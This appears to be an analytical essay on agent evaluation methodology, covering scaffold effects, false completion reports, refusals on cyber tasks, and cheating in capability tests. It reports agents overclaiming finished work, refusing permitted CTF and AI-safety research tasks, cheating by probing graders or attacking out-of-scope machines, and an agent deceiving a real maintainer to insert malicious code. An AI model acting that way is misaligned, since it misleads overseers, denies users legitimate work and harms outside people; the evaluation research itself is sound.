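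The gap doesn't come from the structure of the loop alone, because the ReAct agents also had a different web tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions correctly when it planned first and then executed the plan, and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly when it planned first, significantly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds.

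More activity didn't mean better results either. On the harder questions, agents averaged 22 tool calls in the ReAct loop, 9 with the planner, actor and rater, and 6 when they planned first. All five models still scored lower in the ReAct loop than with the planner, actor and rater, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They also recovered from tool errors less often in the ReAct loop. Starace couldn't identify the reason, but one possible explanation is that the rater can send unfinished work back.

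Starace concludes that a score from one scaffold is a "scaffold-conditional" estimate and doesn't measure the model alone. That seems right, although the size of the effect may differ in current practice, because Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money.

### When the scaffold does part of the agent's work

Kang, Li and colleagues argue in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) that a better score from a heavier scaffold doesn't necessarily mean the agent can do more on its own. Their agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. After each choice, a fixed program trained a vision-language model on the examples and returned its benchmark scores. The agent could then try again, usually for ten rounds.

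With an open prompt, Claude Code mostly adjusted the proportions of data from different sources, and only 27% of its rounds tried a new kind of strategy. The researchers then required it to choose a published method in every round, explain why it applied, adapt it and implement it. The share of rounds that tried a new kind of strategy rose to 67%, and the best result rose from 34.0 to 34.9. The average over three sessions rose only from 33.7 to 34.0, so the evidence for a general improvement is weak. Another heavy scaffold required the agent to write a hypothesis and cite evidence before each change, and it lowered the average to 32.9. Both scaffolds combined several requirements, and the researchers say they can't tell which ones mattered.

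Kang, Li and colleagues distinguish open tasks, which test whether the agent can discover a method, from heavily scaffolded ones, which test whether it can adapt a method after being told to look for one. This distinction is useful even if the improvement is uncertain. They recommend reporting results at several levels of help, from an open instruction to a scripted procedure.

The same applies to GPT's documentation task. A script could give GPT one page at a time until all 81 were published. If that worked, it would show that GPT can publish each page, but the script would be keeping track of the remaining pages.

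### Mistakes, partial submissions and false reports

Agents that stop early often describe the work as finished, which can mean several things. Suppose the second agent on Scrambled Note submits a flag whose second half is a guess. If it thinks the guess is correct, it is mistaken. If it knows it has solved only half the problem and submits anyway, it has made a partial submission. If it also claims to have checked the flag against the file when it hasn't, it has made a false report. A partial submission that says what is missing is honest, even though it earns the same score.

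*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes an unfaithful report that looks like a mistake. The agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two relevant tests passed, and it reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables with certain kinds of key, its code exited before creating the indexes, and the tests hadn't covered that case. Various kinds of overstated success accounted for 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims in that study. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also describes agents whose work passed their own checks but failed the independent evaluation.

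Other reports conflict with what the agent had seen. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed sets of files and left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Some agents claimed a complete review although their context showed otherwise, and others didn't mention the gap. The claims of a complete review were false, but that doesn't prove the agents meant to deceive. An agent may lose track of which files it has opened, and the transcript can't establish what it believed.

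Agents sometimes claim success before they have achieved anything. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments. Among the ten models it analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress on the task, so a missed final detail can't explain those reports.

Estimates of how often agents wrongly claim success vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false success made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks, among agents that sent an explicit completion signal. Chen and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent declared its work verified without a relevant check after its last edit. They found 22 such runs out of 510 in one arm of their test and 32 out of 510 in the other. These are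 shares of all runs, including successes, while the AppWorld figure is a share of failures. A bare completion signal may also give an agent no way to report that it has finished only part of the task, in which case honest partial submissions would count as false success.

The SkillHorizon instructions invite the agent to describe what is missing. But Liu and colleagues counted all failed final answers together, whatever the agent admitted in them, so their 54.0% includes both honest partial submissions and false claims. The difference matters to someone who needs a reliable assistant. If an agent publishes 11 pages and reports that 70 remain, its user at least knows the work is unfinished.

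Having another model read the transcript doesn't reliably show whether the agent succeeded. On AppWorld, the best such judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat long, complex sequences of actions as signs of success, and in another set of tasks, confident closing messages misled them. It's better to inspect the result directly. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) checked whether the new branch existed in the code repository, whether the file contained the change, whether the agent had opened a request to merge it, and whether it had reported the right number of files, rather than asking the agents if they had succeeded.

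A correct result doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels the models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts. To measure false reports, an evaluator therefore has to compare the agent's statements with the log, even in runs that passed.

### Does a check before submission help?

SkillHorizon's confirmation question is a very light check, and GPT's run shows how easily an agent can pass it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of making agents check their work. It tested seven models on parts of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, for some of these designs.

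| Check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt tells the agent to check its work | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Automatic message at the end asks it to inspect its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Automatic message at the end asks it to run and check the result | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| User message rejects the completion and tells it to continue | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The same rejection, with time reserved for repairs | +6.0 | +6.2 |
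| Separate critic reviews the changes against the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| The same critic also sees the agent's transcript | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Asking the agent to look at its work again did little on average. Rejecting its completion helped more, but designs that did this cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline. Some designs used a critic, another model (Qwen3.7-Plus) that started with a fresh context. It could run its own tests but couldn't change the work, so it returned its findings to the agent for repair. Designs with a critic cost at most 1.25 times as much as the baseline, and almost nothing extra on the software bugs.

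The critic probably did better because it could tell the agent what was wrong. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished may respond to a bare rejection by repeating the check that misled it. A bare rejection might be enough for an agent that knows it has left work undone. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of tasks solved and didn't separate these two cases, so this explanation is untested.

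The averages also hide large differences between models. The automatic request to run and check the result raised Qwen3.7-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 10.7 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by the same amount. When the request came as a system message, DeepSeek V4-Flash gained 1.2 points. The size of the steps between reported scores suggests that each benchmark had fewer than 30 tasks, each run three times, so some of these differences are probably noise.

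Checking work can also cause a task to fail. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work, so it deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed part of the setup the task required. The agent tried to rebuild it and failed. The run without the instruction passed.

### Changing one component at a time

Some rows in the table by Zhang and colleagues differ in only one respect. Reserving time for repairs, for instance, added 3.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified with the same kind of rejection. Liu and colleagues' comparison with Codex needs the same treatment. An evaluator could start with GPT-5.6 Sol in the common scaffold and make these changes separately:

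| Single change to the common scaffold | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| Let the agent call business operations directly | Whether the fixed request format and the skill layer cause the failures |
| Use Codex's compaction | Whether the agent loses information it needs later |
| Use Codex's instructions | Whether telling the agent to test and finish its work is enough |
| Use Codex's provider route | Whether the connection or its settings affect the model |
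| Replace the confirmation question with a continuation message | Whether the agent could have done more after it first stopped |

Changing each component only once could still mislead, because components can depend on each other. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) contains a small example in which an agent extracted eligibility criteria from 40 clinical trial protocols. The researchers tested every combination of two components, a set of task skills and a verification loop:

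| | Without verification | With verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without skills | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| With skills | 68.0 | 79.9 |

The scores are F1 percentages, which combine precision and recall. Verification added 7.7 points without the skills and 11.9 with them, so testing it only on the basic agent would have understated its value.

The evaluator should therefore also start with Codex and restore one part of the common scaffold at a time. With five components, testing in both directions takes 12 versions, including the two unchanged scaffolds. The tasks should include documentation or logistics as well as finance, because GPT stopped with most of the work undone in those settings. With 50 finance tasks, 50 others and three runs of each, the experiment would take 3,600 runs, compared with 5,250 in the main SkillHorizon test. For each run, the evaluator would record the goals completed,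 the allowance left, and whether the final message stated what was missing.

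## What should be done with runs in which the agent refuses a cyber task?

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after publishing 11 of 81 pages, which helped nobody. A refusal is harder to judge because the developer may have trained the model to refuse, and refusing may prevent harm.

METR's guidelines classify ethical refusals as spurious failures and let the evaluator correct them. But the evaluator first has to know that the agent refused, and can't tell that from the pass rate.

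### How AISI found the refusals

In October 2025, AISI published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from its private CTFs. Nine models, released by two developers between February 2024 and May 2025, had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The study anonymizes them as A1 to A4 for one developer and B1 to B5 for the other, numbered from oldest to newest. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

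Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking for anything that might make these scores misleading. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had another model, GPT-4.1, label individual messages in a small subset.

The most serious problem was with B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were variants of an apology for not being able to comply. B4 usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of 85 per attempt. The grader rejected each apology as a wrong flag, but submissions were unlimited, so the agent kept apologising.

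An evaluator who looked only at how long the runs lasted would have missed this and thought B4 very persistent, because it almost always followed the scaffold's instruction to call a tool in every message. The breakdown by tool showed that B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

Other models tried the task for a while and then stopped working on it. From their reading, the staff singled out A1, B2 and B3, which would call the task impossible, ask for help, give the user instructions, or sum up their progress and stop calling tools. A1 wrote a long letter to "My dearest friend" explaining that it couldn't access the program files. B2 thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye.

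Almost the same models stood out in the statistics. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in less than 75% of their messages, and two models were below 50%, according to AISI's summary of the study. The typical comment by A1, B2 or B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On the ten unsolved tasks, these long comments became more common as the runs went on, and they tended to appear where the tool calls stopped. By GPT-4.1's classification, B1, B2 and B3 gave up in this way in 20–60% of their messages, for example by writing that nobody could solve the task with the information provided.

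B1 may not belong in this group, because an agent stuck in a loop hasn't necessarily given up. In the transcripts that staff read, B1 had mostly fallen into repeating the same tool calls and comments, and 80% of its tool calls were flag submissions.

### What the checks could miss

GPT-4.1 hardly ever applied its labels to transcripts from A4 and B5, the newest models. B5 may still have been refusing, though, because the phrase search found a standard apology in 10% of its transcripts and a notice about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

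GPT-4.1 could easily have missed refusals by B5. It read only the agent's visible comments, without the tool calls or hidden reasoning, and more than three-quarters of B5's comments were empty. It also labelled only ten failed runs from each of the nine models, which cost about £300. Labelling all 6,390 transcripts at that rate would have cost about £21,000, or somewhat less because successful runs were shorter.

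The policy notices are ambiguous too. They show that something triggered the developer's monitoring system, but the published figures don't show how many of the runs with notices stopped there and how many went on to find the flag.

Phrase searches can also overcount refusals. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), which tested 14 models on 15 hacking challenges, models often apologized for their own incompetence. A search for "sorry" would have counted those apologies as refusals.

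The biggest gap in AISI's study is that nobody reran the refused tasks under different conditions. The researchers think B4 might have scored much higher if they had fixed its refusals, but they can't tell, since B4 may have refused some tasks that it couldn't have solved anyway.

The distribution of refusals across tasks also matters. If B4 refused three of its ten attempts at every task, it still made seven real attempts at each, and the other three probably wouldn't have changed its share of tasks solved at least once by much. If it refused every attempt at about 21 of the 71 tasks, the study provides no evidence about whether it could solve them, and its true score could be up to 30 percentage points higher. The published count is of attempts, so either pattern is possible, although the researchers write as though B4 had left a third of the tasks unattempted.

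### Refusing by declaring the task finished

B4 refused through a tool meant for something else, and two Claude models did something similar in a test involving AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants inside an AI company, would secretly sabotage work such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. A separate model simulated the user and the results of tool calls.

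The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. The models sometimes objected to the purpose of the research or to taking part in their own training. They also said that some changes were too far-reaching to make without approval from people at the company and offered recommendations instead, which is close to permission-seeking.

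In some runs, the agent had to work alone. It had a tool for reporting that the task was complete, and it received a continuation message if it stopped calling tools without using this one. Both Claude models often called the completion tool without attempting the task. A scaffold that accepts this signal would log the run as finished, and an evaluator who later found no work might classify it as a premature success claim. Both labels would be wrong if the agent had refused the task and called the tool only to end the run.

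After two or three of these reminders, the Claude models occasionally reconsidered whether the task was really harmful and started work. An agent that kept refusing received at least five reminders before the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rarely or never refused at first, so the reminders could make little difference to their results.

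These were research tasks, and an agent might respond differently to reminders about a hacking task. But the test shows that a refusal rate depends on when the evaluator measures it. If an agent refuses twice and complies after the third reminder, its first reply better predicts what a user who asks once would get.

### Which targets should an agent refuse to attack?

An evaluator interested in the agent's judgement also has to decide whether a refusal was right. Security professionals use the same techniques as attackers, so the technique alone doesn't settle it. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, propose deciding by the target, and sort targets into three categories:

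| Category | Targets | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Government, healthcare, the power grid and transport | Always refuse |
| Yellow | Everything else, including the targets of most security work | Decide from the context |
| Green | Obvious exercises, such as CTF servers and dummy targets on the user's own machine | Always help |

The researchers chose the red areas because an attack there could quickly cause physical harm or widespread disruption, and they don't claim the list is complete. Since an agent can't reliably verify a user's claim to have permission, they also want it to inspect the target to find out what kind of system it is, and to weigh that together with what the user says before deciding.

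By this standard, every refusal in AISI's study was a mistake, because all 71 tasks were CTFs. Knowing this helps a company that wants a useful security tool, but it doesn't help a safety evaluator score the runs, because a mistaken refusal provides as little evidence about ability as a justified one.

Jones and colleagues built a test around the framework, using 20 web vulnerabilities in two settings. In the first, the vulnerable page was a bare demonstration shown under the web address of a real organisation in one of the red areas. An agent that looked at the page should have recognised it as a dummy and gone ahead, so a refusal counted against it. In the second, the researchers inserted realistic vulnerable pages into the agent's view of a real website, and the agent was supposed to look at the site, recognise it as real, and refuse. Nine further tasks asked only for a plan to assess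 part of a real website, with no attack.

Eight models ran in Codex, five times on each task. The table shows how often the models refused. Utility is the share of dummy pages that the model exploited when the pages had ordinary test addresses, multiplied by the share that it didn't refuse when they had real addresses.

| Model | Refused dummy pages | Utility | Refused realistic pages | Refused to plan |
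| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less | 4% |

Most of the models got this backwards and refused the dummy pages more often than the realistic ones. Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused every dummy page and none of the realistic ones. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, since models that went ahead with the realistic pages often cited the authorisation stated in the prompt. The low refusal rates in the planning tasks are less surprising, because the agents didn't have to attack anything.

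In 18 of the 800 runs on realistic pages, the agent did what the researchers wanted, which was to recognise a real site and then refuse. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but it had first worked out what the target was in only 13 of those. Not knowing that the site was real doesn't explain most of the compliance. When Jones and colleagues cut the transcripts off after the agent's first look at the site and asked the model whether the site was real, six of the eight models said yes at least 61% of the time.

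When a utility score combines refusal and ability, an evaluator can't tell from it why a model scored low. Opus 4.5 scored 13% and Nemotron 2%. Dividing each score by the share of pages the model didn't refuse gives its success rate on those pages, which were dummy pages at test addresses. That rate is about 87% for Opus, so its low score came mainly from refusals. Nemotron's rate is still about 2%, because it rarely refused but could hardly do any of the work.

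### What to do with a refused run

AISI suggests defining a problem in a transcript as anything that affects the claims an evaluator can make from the results. By that definition, how to treat a refusal depends on whose use of the model the evaluator wants to predict. A member of the public gets the product with all its safeguards. A trusted customer, such as a security company that tests its clients' systems, may get a version with fewer. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the developer's filters.

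Counting refusals as failures makes sense when evaluating the public product, since users don't get a solution when it refuses. But the score can mislead if people read it as a limit on ability or use it to rank models. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) ran eight models once on each of 40 CTFs. GPT-4o solved five and Claude 3 Opus solved four, but Claude 3 Opus was one of two models that refused for ethical reasons. A single refusal of a task it could have solved would explain the difference.

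A score that excludes refused runs measures how well the agent does when it tries. It would predict a trusted customer's results only if the agent would do as well on the refused tasks as on the others. There is little reason to expect that, because a model may refuse most often on the tasks that look most dangerous, and those could also be the hardest. If B4's refusals all fell on the same 21 tasks, the score would cover only the other 50, but a reader could easily take it for a score on all 71.

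Repeating refused runs is a better guide to what a member of the public could get by asking again, at least if the developer doesn't suspend accounts that keep triggering its filters. It can also favour models that refuse, because an agent that refuses partway through a run that is going badly gets another attempt, while one that carries on and fails does not.

The evaluator then has to decide how to report repeated attempts. In the test by Souly and colleagues, the evaluator could rewind a conversation after a refusal and try again. Suppose a model refuses the first time and complies the second. Its refusal rate for that task is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 100% if any refusal counts, and 50% if the evaluator averages over attempts. Souly and colleagues define all three measures because they are useful for different questions.

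*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* takes repetition further by crediting a model with a challenge if any attempt succeeded under any of the prompts and settings tried. It treats a refusal as a sign that the evaluator hasn't found a good enough set-up. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a skilled attacker might achieve, but it doesn't help if a safeguard blocks nearly every attempt. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to aggressive safety filtering. In that case, the low score isn't evidence of low ability, however many times the evaluator tried.

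### Telling the agent that the test is authorised

An evaluator can also state in the prompt that the agent is taking part in an authorised test. The results then mainly predict what a trusted customer would get, since that customer could truthfully say something similar. In a CTF the statement is true, so it may clear up a misunderstanding. When Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals while testing prompts for Cybench, they made it clear to the agent that it was doing a security challenge. In the runs they then reported, refusals were rare and came only from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

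A dishonest user can make the same statement, and an agent can't check it. Some models in the test by Jones and colleagues said they would want to see documents proving authorisation, but the researchers point out that anyone could forge such documents.

Models also respond differently to the same explanation, which makes them harder to compare. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who wanted help changing test transcripts so that models would mistake them for real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a note explaining why the work was important. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the note. This is only an anecdote, but if models react this differently, an evaluator who gives them all the same statement is partly measuring how much it affects each model's willingness to help.

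### Testing with safeguards reduced

The most relevant test of the risk from stolen weights uses a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Developers and evaluators can reduce refusals through further training, different instructions or fewer filters. Results from this version can also predict what a trusted customer would get, provided that the developer would give that customer the same access. They are weak evidence about the public product, and a headline that reports the score without mentioning the reduced safeguards will make that product look more dangerous than it is.

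The score may also misrepresent what the thief could do. Extra training can raise or lower a model's abilities as well as its willingness. The modified model may still give soft refusals, which a search for apologies wouldn't catch. An outside evaluator usually also has to trust what the developer says about the version being supplied.

"Safeguards on" can mean several things, because the model's trained refusals and the developer's filters can be on or off separately. Someone who steals the model's weights escapes the filters immediately but has to do some work to remove the refusals. A trusted customer might get relaxed filters but a model that still refuses. If evaluators report only that safeguards were off, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the thief or the customer.

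The older results show why this information belongs next to the score. According to a note beside the 3CB results, safety filtering limited the o1 models. Without that note, a reader would probably conclude that the models were bad at hacking. AISI's figure for policy notices shows that the developer's monitoring was active during B5's runs, which a reader could not tell from its 55% pass rate. AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores. For refusals, the most useful additions would be the number of refused attempts at each task, the safeguards in force, and whether the prompt described the test as authorised.

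### Settling a disputed case

Suppose B4's developer says the model couldn't have solved the tasks it refused, and a critic says it could. The existing transcripts might settle part of the argument. If B4 refused some attempts at a task but solved it in another, the critic is right about that task. If B4 made several serious attempts and used its whole budget each time without solving it, the developer has a good case.

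That leaves any tasks that B4 refused in all ten attempts. The evaluator could run those again under different conditions, with the same tools and budget each time:

| Test | What a success would show |
| --- | --- |
| Public product, original prompt | A member of the public could get the result by asking again |
| Public product, with a true statement that the test is authorised | A customer with permission could get it, and so might a dishonest user |
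| Filters off and trained refusals reduced | Someone with the weights could get it |

With 21 such tasks, running each ten times under each condition would take 630 runs, about a tenth of the number in AISI's study. The evaluator should also give the public and modified versions ordinary programming tasks that neither would refuse. If the modified version did much worse on those, its failures on the cyber tasks might come from the extra training. If it did much better, its successes on the cyber tasks might not show what the original model could do.

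People who don't know which version produced a transcript should then sort the failures into refusals, soft refusals and serious attempts. If the modified version solved tasks that the public product kept refusing, B4's original score would not reassure anyone worried about theft. If it made serious attempts and failed every time, as Kinniment and colleagues' phishing agent did once overseers overrode its refusals, the developer's claim would be well supported for that budget. If it mostly gave up or told the user what to do, the dispute would remain unresolved, because B4 would still not have made a serious attempt.

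## Does pressing agents to persist distort the result in the other direction?

A continuation message can get a serious attempt from an agent that would otherwise have stopped, but it can also push an agent that has run out of permitted ideas towards forbidden ones. Suppose the first agent on Scrambled Note declares the script irreversible and the scaffold tells it to keep working. The agent has nobody to ask, and its only tool for ending the run is the one that submits a flag. It may notice its mistake, but it may also guess or look for the flag somewhere off limits, such as the grading program.

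If the agent gets the flag by cheating and nobody notices, a score that was too low becomes too high. Suppose 30 of 100 runs stop early, and after a continuation message nine of them succeed honestly and three succeed by cheating. The score rises by 12 points, but only nine of those points reflect the skill the task tests.

### How often agents cheat on cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) looks for cheating in AISI's own cyber tests. It defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or breaks an explicit rule, and that aims at the goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. None of the prompts told the models to cheat, but every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, tried to in at least some of its runs.

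AISI found the attempts with a monitor, another language model that read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled any rule-breaking. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its labels with cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The monitor may miss more than this comparison suggests, because the cheating that staff find by hand is probably more obvious.

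Models commonly cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the rate depends a good deal on how a developer trains its models.

When asked afterwards, the agents didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. The agents often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning either, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

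AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. Manual review is a fairly strong safeguard for a CTF, since a reviewer can usually trace where the flag came from. But reviewers can't count the cheating they miss, and AISI expects detection to become harder as models improve. Cheating can also leave a result in doubt even when reviewers find it, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

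A run that breaks the rules can still be evidence of ability. An agent that gets into the grading system has shown that it can break into something, which an evaluator worried about stolen weights would want to know. But the run isn't evidence that the agent can do the task it was assigned.

The study didn't vary how strongly the prompts urged agents to persist, but one case suggests that such urging may distort results. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leaked information, but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

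### Nineteen actions on the live internet

A more serious case came to light on 28 July 2026. AISI had been running seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

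Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the models this way, because AISI hasn't established that they ran under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left materials online that agents in other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used.

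Most of the actions came from one long run, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. Neither the project nor the maintainer was involved in the test. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI ended all the runs and worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

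### What AISI had told the agents

A later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes the system prompt. It tells the agent not to give up if its first approach fails, to try other methods, and to think carefully about why the earlier ones didn't work. It also forbids partial flags and guesses. The agent has a tool for submitting the flag, but no way to ask for help or report that the task seems impossible.

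The task made a few machines and subnets within the exercise off limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

AISI names the agent's persistence as one reason it went out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

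Outside commentators disagree about how much the test is to blame. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) concludes from the prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people asked a system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places more of the blame on the models, noting that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful.

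### Would a clearer rule have stopped the attack?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the loophole explanation by returning to the moment just before the Mythos 5 agent submitted its malicious code. They compacted the history into a summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued, with a simulator supplying the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet.

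Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section that explicitly told the agent not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the prohibition ever failed. The drop from 25 runs to 3 is just as important for test design. The agent wasn't stopped by being told that the maintainers were out of scope, but it mostly complied when told what not to do. This partly supports the loophole explanation, although an agent that reads "out of scope" and attacks anyway isn't simply exploiting a gap in the rules.

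Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions.

Compaction may have made the problem worse. The agent's original summary described real people as "personas", but the researchers removed that wording before their experiments. Kang and colleagues' agents passed on mistaken conclusions that a task was impossible in the same way.

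Continuing for longer didn't correct the mistake either. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn, it became more likely as the attack went on to say that the maintainer was simulated. It had little reason to, since another model judged that the new tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in only one.

### The same kind of prompt with eight models

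Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. One summary described more than 19 hours without any access to the target. The published sample prompts again tell the agent not to give up and give it no way to end the task except submitting the flag. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

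| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
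| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Urging an agent to persist isn't enough to cause an attack, since several models hardly ever attempted one. Ability could also explain some of the differences between models. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, and the rate of attempts rises from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But ability can't explain all the differences, because the rate falls sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

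That fall is hard to interpret too. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may have behaved better because of better training, or because they suspected what the researchers were looking for. Astra's result has the opposite problem, because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

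One finding is that models, in their reasoning, sometimes cited a generic user message telling them to continue the task as authorisation for going ahead with an attack. An agent may therefore take an automatic continuation message as permission, even if it never asked for any.

But neither Järviniemi and colleagues nor AISI, in its earlier study, removed the line about not giving up or compared runs with and without a continuation message. Pressing agents to persist plausibly makes them break more rules on cyber tasks, but these studies don't show that it does.

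### Giving agents another way out

Coding experiments provide better evidence about the effect of letting agents stop or ask for help. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong and colleagues, uses programming problems in which a test contradicts the specification, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), telling GPT-5 to stop and report conflicting tests reduced its cheating from 92% to 1% on the simple problems. On tasks in larger code repositories, cheating fell to 9% when agents could ask for human intervention.

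The effect is very large on the simple problems, where an agent can see that a test is contradictory. But an agent that has failed to break into a server for 19 hours can't easily tell whether there is a way in, so it has less reason to use an exit and may be wrong when it does.

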